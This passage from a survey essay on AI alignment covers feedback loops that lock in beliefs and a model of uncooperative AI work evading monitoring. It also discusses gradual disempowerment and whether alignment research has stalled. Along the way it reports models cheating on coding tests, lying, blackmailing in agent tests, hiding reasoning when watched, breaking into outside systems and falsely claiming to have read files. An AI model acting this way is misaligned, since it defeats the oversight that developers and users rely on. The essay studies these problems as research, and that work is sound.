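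Diversity fell in all four discussions, and each group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. The average belief about whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring rose from close to 0.5 to around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs gave similar results.

The instructions made some of this more likely. They described the authority as having expertise, specified how much agents should trust it, and required agents to take an unambiguous stance. That last requirement may partly explain why the groups ended at the extremes. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulations show that beliefs converged but not whether they would have resisted correction.

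Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree, and focused on those related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a set drawn entirely from one cluster of 1,000 would score about 0.5.

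The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. People may have found new uses for the models, which would increase diversity. Across all users, diversity tended to fall as the most active people used the models more, but to rise among less active people.

A separate test compared trends before and after the site switched to a new version of a model. If new versions had learned from users' recent data, the loop should speed up at each switch. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards after all three switches with available data. After one of these switches, the trend in another measure of diversity shifted in the opposite direction, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

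Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for language, time and other differences. All six measures suggested that diversity fell after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. On the main measure, a result at least as strong would occur about 7% of the time if updates had no effect.

The timing suggests that updates mattered, but not why. A new version might be better at some tasks and attract different questions, without any feedback from earlier users' beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. The topics people ask about also differ from what they believe, so a user who asks fewer moral questions has not necessarily adopted a false moral belief.

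Randomised experiments could separate these explanations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run them on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension to change the answers some people see.

The paper does not study beliefs about AI safety, so applying it to them is an inference. The loop could form if alignment researchers asked AI assistants whether a method works, and the assistants had learned their answers from the same researchers' papers. The researchers' own experiments would be the private measurements. But those experiments usually measure proxies for alignment, so a shared bias could mislead even a group well below the threshold.

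### When people hand over more of their thinking

*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* extends the loop from beliefs to abilities. It follows people's cognitive capacity *H*, the quality of the data they produce *Q*, and the capability *M* of models trained on that data. The share of thinking that people hand over to AI is *u*. With the relations that the paper uses in its simulation, the equations are:

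rate of change of *H* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*₁

rate of change of *Q* = *cH* − *d*α*uM* + *r*₂

rate of change of *M* = *eQ* − *f*αβ*uM* + *r*₃

The *r* terms represent outside help, such as education, careful selection of data and technical innovation. The remaining letters are positive constants. People gain ability by thinking for themselves and lose it by relying on AI. Their ability improves the data, while AI-generated material degrades it, and better data improves the models.

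Xuening Wu and colleagues describe a system that can improve jointly, stay in a fragile balance, or decline towards a state with little diversity. They claim that it changes abruptly from a good state to a bad one when reliance passes a critical level. But their equations are linear and, for every level of reliance above zero, have exactly one steady state, which is stable. That state gets worse as reliance grows, but there is no level beyond which the decline becomes irreversible.

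If *a* = *b* = 1 and there is no outside help, *H* settles at (1 − *u*)/*u* in the long run. That is 4 if people hand over 20% of their thinking and 0.25 if they hand over 80%. If they later return to 20%, *H* climbs back to 4. Education could also raise *H* without any change in reliance. At 80% reliance, *H* would be 1.5 if *r*₁ were 1.

A real point of no return might exist if people relied more on AI as their own ability declined, since the added reliance would then weaken their ability further. Wu and colleagues leave this out of their model by treating reliance as a fixed number. They describe their work as conceptual and haven't validated it with data.

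### Cooperative and uncooperative AI workforces

In 2026, David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of whether developers can keep control as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. It examines how bad behaviour might pass between generations of AI even if monitoring still catches some of it, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry that each generation might wrongly certify the next.

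The model divides AI development work into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to produce the same behaviour in later systems. A single AI system can do both kinds of work, so one that misbehaves in 5% of tasks contributes 5% of its work to the uncooperative part.

Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI work and *c* = 1 − *u* the cooperative share. Human work, *h*, is measured relative to all AI work. The amount of new uncooperative work is

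*F*ᵤ = (1 − *R*) × [*k*(*c* + *h*) + *su*]

Leakage, *k*, is the share of cooperative and human effort that accidentally produces uncooperative work. The rate of spread, *s*, shows how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. Repair intercepts a share *R* of the result. The uncooperative share then changes according to

*u*′ = 1.75 × (*F*ᵤ/*F* − *u*)

where *F* is all new work, after subtracting what repair destroys. The model measures time by the growth of AI work instead of by the calendar, so *u*′ is the rate of change per 2.7-fold increase in AI work. Faster progress therefore leads to the same outcomes in less time. (This version uses one leakage rate for people and AI, as the central estimate does.)

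Repair depends on a contest between monitoring and evasion. People and cooperative AI systems find and document faults, then fix them at a certain rate. Uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection, and the growth of AI work creates new places for faults to hide even if nobody hides them. If *b* stands for documented faults awaiting repair, *f* for repaired ones and *e* for everything that escapes monitoring, then:

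detected share = (*b* + *f*)/(*b* + *f* + *e*)

*R* = *f*/(*b* + *f* + *e*)

As AI work grows, developers have to keep adding to *b* and *f* just to maintain these shares. The model captures this by diluting old stocks:

*b*′ = new documentation − ρ*b* − *b*

*f*′ = ρ*b* − *f*

*e*′ = new evasion − *e*

Here ρ is the repair rate. The starting values are partly estimates and partly guesses.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
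|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share at the start | 5% | Observed misbehaviour of about 2.5%, doubled because monitoring misses some |
| Leakage | 6.2% | The rate that would produce the current share |
| Rate of spread | 1 | Assumption that neither kind of work has an advantage |
| Detected share at the start | 50% | Indirect evidence, with a range of 30% to 90% |
| Repair rate | 1.27 | Falling misbehaviour scores in five Anthropic system cards |
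| Evasion compared with monitoring | 2 to 1 | Judgement that uncooperative systems would try harder |

At the start, human work is five times AI work, and repair intercepts about 28% of uncooperative output. Leakage produces about 0.37 units of uncooperative work (0.062 × 5.95), and existing uncooperative work adds 0.05. After repair, about 0.30 units remain, which is 5.1% of the 5.92 units of new work, so the uncooperative share barely changes.

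Once human work becomes negligible, leakage and spread together produce about 0.11 units of uncooperative work from the same 5% share. The same repair leaves 0.078 out of 0.98 units, or 8%, so the share rises. This happens because there is less human work to dilute uncooperative work as it reproduces itself, not because the AI systems have become worse at avoiding mistakes.

On the central path, AI work equals human work after about a year. Roughly 1.4 years later, AI work reaches about ten times human work and the uncooperative share passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats as high risk. The share passes 20% more than five years after AI work equals human work, then levels off near 25%. By the model's equations, monitoring at that stage would detect only about a third of uncooperative work, so developers would observe a rate of about 8%.

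Without leakage, and once human work is negligible, a small uncooperative share can grow only if *s*(1 − *R*) is above 1. Its central value is 0.72, so repair alone would gradually eliminate uncooperative work. But leakage replenishes it, and uncooperative systems then weaken monitoring. The next table, calculated from the equations, shows how the long-run result changes with leakage from AI work, with everything else at its central value.

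| Leakage from AI work | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9% |
| 6.2% | 25% |
| 7% | 32% |
| 8.5% | Near 100% |

In the model, the uncooperative share of AI development work levels off if the leakage rate is below about 8%. Above that rate, correction cannot keep up, and each increase in the share weakens monitoring enough to cause another, until almost all the work is uncooperative. A small error in estimating leakage could therefore make the model predict the wrong outcome, though EleutherAI considers it unreliable when the uncooperative share is high.

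EleutherAI found that the share would stay below 10% on the central path if leakage were about half the estimate, or if uncooperative work spread at less than 70% of the cooperative rate. It would also stay below 10% if developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring, or if they repaired known faults about six times as fast. Even very fast repair would leave the share around 8%, because developers can't repair faults they haven't found.

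Rising misbehaviour usually gives some warning. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different assumptions, and the share stayed below 10% in the long term in 35% of runs. That figure was 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI work equalled human work, and 29% if it was higher. But every good run had a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of its own, so a clean record couldn't prove that development was safe.

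A sudden deterioration should be easier to see than a slow one, because uncooperative systems need time to develop ways to hide. Being easier to see may not help if the change is too fast for anyone to respond. When EleutherAI allowed leakage and spread to vary over time, the share of good outcomes fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that all the misbehaviour developers now observe can reproduce itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true today but expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could reproduce itself, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. Nobody has measured the rate of spread well either, and the 2-to-1 advantage for evasion is a guess.

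The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same older models, and Anthropic's system cards show that they tend to. But the AI systems that judged the audits also changed, so stricter judging could have produced the same pattern. The model's stronger prediction is that observed misbehaviour will begin to rise faster as AI systems take over development, if developers don't increase their safety efforts.

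### Losing the power to insist on a correction

Developers in that model can still respond if they notice a problem. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine how people could lose the ability to respond as AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

The argument is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. If AI also gave the government more influence over what citizens read and believed, they would find it harder to organise against it. People who lost power in one area could therefore find it harder to defend their power in another.

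*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) concludes that a gradual loss of human power could lead to an existential catastrophe even without a dramatic advance in AI or an openly hostile system. Existing incentives might be enough to cause it. Each AI system could do what its owner wanted, so the systems themselves would not have to be misaligned. But people would have less power to correct a misaligned system if one appeared.

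The main objection comes from Tom Davidson, who argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and that they could use powerful AI to help them respond. He contrasts this with a sudden AI takeover, which might become obvious only when it was too late. On this view, researchers should work on sudden dangers first and leave gradual ones until they are easier to study.

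One reply is that people may understand a problem and still be unable to agree on a solution. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the disempowerment argument, told Wiblin in an interview that ordinary competition could cause a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned personal AI. A company that kept people in important jobs might lose business to one that didn't, so its managers could have to replace those people even if they saw where this was leading.

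Wiblin also objected in the interview that if people own all the AI systems, they receive the profits and so need not become poorer. But owners depend on a state to protect their property, and people who lost their savings couldn't recover by working if their labour had no value. Ownership is also likely to be unequal, so those with few shares in AI companies might lose power even if human owners as a group did not.

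Supporters sometimes compare humanity's possible future to that of the British monarch, in whose name officials still collect taxes but who has little say over how the government spends them. The comparison shows that formal authority can last long after real control is gone, though it is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

The disagreement depends on whether people's understanding of the problem grows faster than their bargaining power shrinks. If people do 80% of all work, a general strike stops most of the economy. If they do 5%, it may achieve little, even though everyone can see the problem by then. As a rough illustration, suppose understanding is proportional to the share of work that AI does, bargaining power is proportional to the share people still do, and people's ability to respond is the product of the two. That ability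 is greatest when AI does half the work, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when AI does 90%. Under these assumptions, Davidson would be right that people could respond better later than at the very beginning, but waiting for complete evidence would be a mistake.

*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios also assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A political backlash that cut investment or restricted AI could interrupt both, but only if it came while governments and companies still needed the public's cooperation.

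### What could still reverse each process

"Irreversible" has a precise meaning only in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, and even there it depends on trust staying high.

| Account | What would make the error permanent | What could still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lock-in Hypothesis* | Repeated claims outgrow new evidence | Lower trust, or removing repeated claims |
| *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* | Nothing in the equations as simulated | Less reliance on AI, education and better data |
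| EleutherAI | Uncooperative systems do nearly all AI development | More monitoring and faster repair while cooperative systems predominate |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Institutions no longer need people or respond to them | Action while people still have bargaining power |

In EleutherAI's equations, increasing monitoring after the share had reached 25% would bring it back down. But the equations can't show that acting this late would work, because they leave out the possibility that a large uncooperative workforce would attack cooperative systems or try to capture them, instead of only avoiding detection. They also don't account for how people might respond to bad news by moving resources from expanding AI to repairing it, which would help.

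Developers can prepare to correct past errors by preserving old models, audits and records of the work those models did. EleutherAI recommends applying each new audit to older models as well. If a new audit found twice as much misbehaviour in last year's model as the original audit had, developers would know that the original had caught at most half of it. Once several new audits in a row found little more, developers could estimate how much the model had misbehaved.

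This information would arrive late, and by then the model might already have helped build its successors. EleutherAI therefore suggests using older, better-understood AI systems for AI development instead of the newest ones. If developers waited a year before letting a model work on its successors, auditors would have a year to find its faults before it could pass them on. Waiting would slow progress, and a company whose competitors didn't wait would have a strong reason to abandon the rule.

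## Has alignment research stalled, and what would explain it?

Holding a model back for a year helps only if researchers can use that time to find its faults. Some people doubt they could, because they think alignment research has stalled. Others are much more confident. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, for example, quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

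A stall could mean that researchers produce fewer results, that their results don't apply to stronger systems, or that alignment improves more slowly than capabilities.

The number of results is almost certainly growing. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, held its first alignment workshop a few months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its December 2025 workshop drew over 300 people, more than any before it, according to *AI in 2025*. Herd and cousin_it (2026) write in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that substantial money now goes to alignment. AI assistants have also made researchers more productive. In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff rather than lose the assistants. But more activity doesn't necessarily make AI systems better aligned.

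### Better scores on current models

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, makes a strong case for steady progress in *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote before the break-ins of summer 2026. Early in 2025 he was nervous about models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception. He wrote an internal memo about the danger, which he now says aged badly.

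His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in these audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic also nearly eliminated harmful actions such as blackmail by models acting as agents, by adding some training examples, practice tasks and reward data.

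Evaluation awareness could have produced some of this improvement, but Leike thinks its effect was small. His team found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests. The final model recognised fewer tests and also misbehaved less. If awareness had been hiding most of the misbehaviour, removing the data should have made the scores worse. Leike doesn't claim this holds for other developers' models, and later Claude models have recognised tests more often.

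Alignment researchers can't take credit for all of the improvement. In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether a machine could learn human values at all. Developers then began training models on vast amounts of human writing, which gave the models a fair understanding of those values. Transformer describes this as one reason for the new optimism, but developers adopted the method mainly because it made models more capable. A future change in training could just as easily make alignment harder.

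Progress on general audits seems to have slowed in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5 overall, but more often in some ways. A low rate leaves less room for improvement, and later models did improve on particular tests, such as staying inside a sandbox. Audits helped developers reduce the faults they tested for, but other faults appeared that year, including agents from several developers breaking into outside systems.

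Alignment research looks slow partly because safety is harder to demonstrate than capability. One success shows that a model can solve a hard problem, but to show that a model is safe, researchers need evidence that nobody can make it behave unsafely. Navaie argues that this makes a 99.9% score less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Alignment research would therefore look slower than capability research even if both fields were equally competent.

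### Developers' risk ratings

Anthropic rates the overall alignment risk of its new models in words. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning properties and cited a "very low" rating for the more capable Claude Fable 5. The rating for Opus 5 was also "very low", but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic reportedly raised the rating to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

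A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less well aligned, because the risk also depends on what the model could do if it were misaligned. In a simple form:

risk = P(the model is misaligned) × P(serious harm if it is misaligned)

Suppose a developer halves the chance that a model is misaligned, from 4% to 2%, but greater capability raises the chance that a misaligned model causes serious harm from 1% to 5%. The overall risk of such harm is then two and a half times as high (0.1% instead of 0.04%), even though the model is more likely to be aligned.

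Thezvi thinks alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. He adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic's risk ratings fit his view but can't show how fast the gap is growing, since Anthropic used "very low" for several models even as it judged the risk to be increasing. Anthropic also rates its own models, which are becoming harder to assess.

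GPT-6 Astra illustrates that difficulty. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra recognised about half of its safety testers' tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### Methods for stronger systems

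Even optimists accept that the hardest part of the problem remains unsolved. Leike writes that researchers are still working on "easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models produce. Once they can't, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 trying to help people supervise hard tasks without clear criteria for success, and made little progress. Their best guess is that this was because extra reasoning didn't help on the tasks they could check.

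Several other researchers are satisfied with current models but worried about future ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) and says he remains very worried. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that simple methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that developers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

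Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become more alarmed. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls the existing fixes "promising but partial". He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes makes them cheat more cleverly. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

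Several weak approaches could still have a good chance of success between them. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of being sufficient, the chance that at least one was sufficient would be 78% (1 − 0.6³). If they shared an assumption, that chance could be little more than 40%.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. In November, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These estimates don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes under different conditions and the year's worst incidents happened between them. But they make it hard to treat either optimism or alarm as the field's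 settled view.

Alignment research has not stalled in output or in its effect on current models. But it is probably falling behind capabilities, and it has made little progress on supervising work that people can't judge. Any explanation of a stall has to account for why researchers can fix visible faults but have done much less about this harder problem.

### The streetlight effect

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, the independent researcher John Wentworth blames the streetlight effect. He says most of the field works on problems because they are easy, not because humanity must solve them to survive.

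His main explanation is selection. He imagines two researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets some small, tangible results. He and his funders feel that he is making progress, so he continues.

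Attrition can shift a field toward easy problems even if nobody makes a bad decision. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, half of the first group and 10% of the second give up. After three years, about 13 people remain on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one, so the easy problem has 85% of the researchers. The model explains why researchers cluster around easy problems, but Wentworth acknowledges that those problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

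He adds that individuals turn away from hard problems before they have properly considered them. A researcher might see that a capable AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, wonder how to work without reliable feedback, and find no starting point. She then returns to an easier version of the problem and finds a reason to, perhaps that it will help with near-term systems.

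Wentworth thinks most of the field's recruits lack the technical knowledge to do better, since many come through university clubs associated with effective altruism. He recommends recruiting people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and keeping them mostly separate from the existing community. His evidence is that such people tend to see how to start on the hard problems. This is much weaker evidence than results would be, and it relies on Wentworth's own judgment of whether they have found a way to start.

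He assumes that the field is working on the wrong problems, and links to other posts for the argument. Critics reply that work on tractable problems builds up over time. Today's systems came from work on neural language models, which specialists dismissed for years as imitating the surface of language without understanding it. Many researchers also thought that simply making these models larger was unoriginal. Interpretability might develop in the same way, from studies of small models to tools for identifying the aims of large ones.

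Wentworth argues that poor work is normal in any field, but in alignment the poor work spreads best. He judges a result by whether it will still matter once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and AI systems have changed in ways nobody can predict. By that standard he rates interpretability above most other work, though he doubts there is enough time for it.

Another objection is that people who theorise for years without experiments get few signals that they have gone wrong, and that a proof that one method can fail in the worst case doesn't show that a combination of methods will fail in practice. An older post, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, also complains that very little research addresses the core difficulties with a workable plan. But it criticises Christiano's mathematical work, on the grounds that progress in deep learning has come almost entirely from experiments.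 Wentworth and this critic agree that the field's research is misdirected, but they would send researchers in nearly opposite directions.

Leike lists areas where researchers can now measure progress, including scalable oversight, automated auditing and methods of controlling untrusted models. He welcomes this because automated researchers could then work on them. Wentworth could fairly object that the problems where progress is easiest to measure may not be the ones that matter most. Testing old fixes on new models would help settle the disagreement. If a technique that reduced deception in 2025 still works on models several generations later, the tractable work is accumulating. Wentworth's case is stronger if researchers have to start again with each generation.

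### The median researcher

A related argument, also associated with Wentworth, is that even a field with some excellent researchers may adopt the methods its typical member finds convincing, since typical members write most of the papers and reviews.

Suppose a field has 500 researchers and a popular test has a flaw that only 50 of them can see. Those 50 stop using the test. The other 450 keep using it, review one another's papers and train newcomers, so it remains the standard. Better leaders wouldn't help much, because the problem is the typical researcher's level of understanding. Hiring more people of the same ability wouldn't help either.

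An average researcher's mistaken preferences may matter less, however, if the field's leaders have good judgement. When eminent life scientists died, newcomers entered their subfields with different ideas, which suggests that a few leading people can influence a field's direction more than its typical members do. Alignment research is also quite centralised, with a few laboratories and funders deciding which projects to support.

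Typical standards can also rise. Psychologists changed their ordinary practices after many of their findings failed to replicate. That took public failures that were hard to explain away, but it didn't require cleverer researchers. Alignment researchers have had plenty of such failures in 2026, so a change in which tests they trust over the next few years would be some evidence about how fixed the field's typical standards are.

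### Laboratories as employers

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose models they study. Wentworth describes how this could distort the field's ideas. He imagines a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI before anyone else but also needs a safety strategy. One expert believes that alignment is incompatible with a race, while another has a theory that might permit racing if read generously. The executive adopts the convenient theory, and the company then simplifies it until it suits racing even better.

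A company can influence research just by choosing whom to hire. As with the funder in Holman and Bruner's model, nobody has to change their mind for money. Competition adds to the pressure, and Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

This better explains why companies might ignore research than why the research would slow down. Astra's testers did their job, for example, and their uncertainty didn't stop the release. Moving them to a university would have made them more independent, but OpenAI would still have decided what to do with their findings.

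Researchers outside the laboratories also lack the access that some experiments require. Leike's team could remove a dataset from a leading model's training and see what happened, which no outsider could have done. Companies can give outsiders access to models, but the companies choose the terms. If no researchers worked inside the laboratories, the field might understand the newest systems less well, even if it published more criticism of them.

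Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned since the break-ins. If they go on to study different questions or publish less reassuring findings than similar colleagues who stayed, employment at the labs probably affects the research. But those who resigned may already have been more critical, so the comparison would have to account for what each person published before the resignations.

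The article's explanation is that companies teach models to cheat and flatter by training them on narrow measures such as user approval and success on benchmarks. It recommends measures that are harder to game and models for clearly defined fields, such as law. The explanation plausibly accounts for why models misbehave, and Christiano describes a similar mechanism. But it doesn't explain why research on supervising more capable systems is slow, since that research lacks the better measures the article recommends.

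### A small, young field

The simplest explanation is that alignment research hasn't had enough people or time, which doesn't require closed minds or bad incentives. Greenblatt has estimated that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. Transformer reports that he has also written that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try".

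*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 survey of the field's progress, compares the possible scale of the problem with the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money. Clear evidence that alignment was a problem of that size would justify far more funding, while clear evidence that it was close to impossible would justify an enforced pause.

Money might have a limited effect even if this explanation is correct. Suppose the rate of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by 41%. If capability research became twice as fast in the same period, alignment would still lose ground.

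Funding could also increase the wrong kind of work. In the streetlight example, a field twice as large would still have 85% of its researchers on the easy problem after three years. Both explanations can therefore fit a field that grows quickly but solves few hard problems. They differ on whether output on those problems grows in proportion to the field's size or hardly at all, and nobody seems to have measured this.

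### Is safety too complex to verify?

The explanations so far all assume that a better-run field would do better. Other authors think the problem itself is the obstacle. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This view leaves room for better methods, but others claim to have proofs of more fundamental limits.

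Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, starts from how much risk people accept. The more people an accident could kill, the rarer it has to be. If *F* is how often accidents happen and *N* is the number of deaths in each, a common rule is

*F* × *N*^α ≤ *k*

where *k* is a constant and α is at least 1. When α is 1, an accident that would kill ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Yao infers that, as AI becomes more powerful, the acceptable rate of error falls towards zero. The proof requires the possible damage to grow without limit. Real damage has a limit, since no accident can kill more than everyone, so the acceptable rate would be extremely low but not zero.

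Yao then argues that nobody can check for such low rates. If a system with yes-or-no inputs behaves safely exactly when a logical formula with the same inputs is true, then the system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every possible input. A quick general way to check safety would therefore also quickly recognise all formulas that are always true. Most computer scientists believe no quick method for this exists.

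This part of the argument is sound, but Yao's proof covers only error rates below one in 2^*m*, the share that a single unsafe combination of *m* binary inputs would represent. This range shrinks as systems become more complex, contrary to Yao's claim that it includes the error rate required of high-stakes systems, such as one in a billion, for any sufficiently complex system. With 29 inputs there are about 537 million combinations, so the proof covers a requirement of one in a billion, but a computer could try every combination. With 30 inputs there are over a billion, and the proof no longer covers that requirement.

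For larger systems, developers can estimate error rates by random testing. If a system passes three billion random tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a billion cases. This would be expensive, and it works only if the tests resemble real use. It would fail against an attacker who looks for rare failures, or a model that recognises tests. Yao makes a similar point in defending worst-case analysis, arguing that a capable misaligned system would seek out the cases its developers had missed. That is a serious reason for worry, but it depends on how such systems behave, not on the complexity proof.

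Yao also claims that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible neural networks, so someone picking a network at random would never find one. Yao tries to prove this by arguing that a tiny change to any safe network could make it unsafe. That may be true of a network that only just meets the safety standard, but Yao also assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the network's settings, so a network that comfortably exceeds the standard stays safe after small enough changes. Suppose the required margin is 0.1, a network has a margin of 0.3, and changing its settings by some distance lowers the margin by at most twice that distance. Then every network within a distance of 0.1 is also safe, so the set of safe networks has measure greater than zero.

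Yao's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 simple systems picked at random, 186 (0.372%) met a hazard limit of 1%. Systems that met this fairly lax standard were rare, but random sampling still found some.

A rule can be rare among all possible rules and still be easy to build. Yao calculates that a system with four yes-or-no inputs can follow any of 65,536 rules, and assumes that only one of them is safe. But only one of those rules turns on a lamp exactly when all four switches are on, and an electrician can wire that circuit in minutes. Developers also train networks towards a goal rather than picking them at random, so safety depends on how well the training works.

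Yao also argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, yet can make it safe only with examples that would require such a list. But people use machine learning because it can generalise from an incomplete set of examples. It often generalises imperfectly, so perfect safety can't be guaranteed, but there is no contradiction in a high degree of safety.

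Rare disasters are harder. OpenAI's search for incidents covered billions of agent runs, so developers can collect examples of many one-in-a-million failures. But they can't wait for examples of a disaster that would be unacceptable even once, so they would have to learn from simulations or milder failures.

### Can anyone specify human values?

Austin Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* offers a philosophical argument rather than a proof. It identifies three problems with methods that write down or learn a fixed account of human values and then train a system to follow it. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality can conflict, with no common scale for weighing them. And a capable AI system changes the world, so an account of values that fitted the old world may not fit the new one.

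Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that they undermine one another. Collecting more data about people's choices helps less if those choices reflect conflicting values. Keeping values separate, rather than on one scale, postpones the difficulty until the system has to act, and it fails if the values change meaning. "Transparency", for example, once meant giving a clear explanation. Models can now give clear explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers, so a rule written for the old meaning no longer gives people what they wanted from it.

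Spizzirri partly accepts the reply that developers can keep updating the account, but says each update only replaces one fixed version with another. He wants a system whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, and concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible.

The snapshots matter less if developers replace them often. Suppose changes in the world make a snapshot wrong in an additional 1% of cases each month. If developers update it every six months and each update corrects it fully, it is wrong in about 3% of cases on average. Monthly updates would reduce this to about 0.5%. Spizzirri accepts that current methods suit narrow tools that people monitor, but he worries that a powerful autonomous system might exploit the errors faster than developers could correct them.

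The incidents of 2026 give his theory little support, because they didn't involve deep disagreements about values. Developers had trouble getting models to follow rules that almost everybody accepts. An agent asked to research medical spending shouldn't break into a government portal, and one that skipped half the files shouldn't claim to have read them all. The specification trap might become important later, once systems have to make decisions that people disagree about.

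In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann combines arguments of both kinds. He cites proofs that no procedure can verify every interesting property of every sufficiently general program, and others that verification is impractically slow even for some simple kinds of network. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. A developer needs to verify only the system it intends to release, and it could choose a design that is easier to check. The proofs rule out a certificate that covers every design and every situation.

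Großmann argues against accepting a system that is merely good enough, because even a small failure rate causes many failures when a system is widely used. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails 100 times a day. That may be tolerable when the failures are wrong earnings figures, but not when they are attacks on hospitals. The objection is important, but a lower failure rate still means fewer attacks, so it is no reason to think alignment research is futile.

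He also argues that aligned systems can produce bad results together. One study he cites used models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles. Groups of agents built from these models achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that such studies don't show the individual agents were perfectly aligned. If he is right, researchers could make every model safer and see less benefit than they expected, which would look like a stall from outside.

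These three works show at most that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation, not that developers can't build a well-aligned system. That limit may matter less if developers can recover from failures. Garriga-Alonso argues that they can fail many times, learn from their mistakes and still be all right. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *The Problem*, fears that AI systems will become too powerful before developers have enough time to do this. Developers have survived their mistakes so far and improved their monitoring after several of them, which supports Garriga-Alonso's view for systems that people can still switch off.

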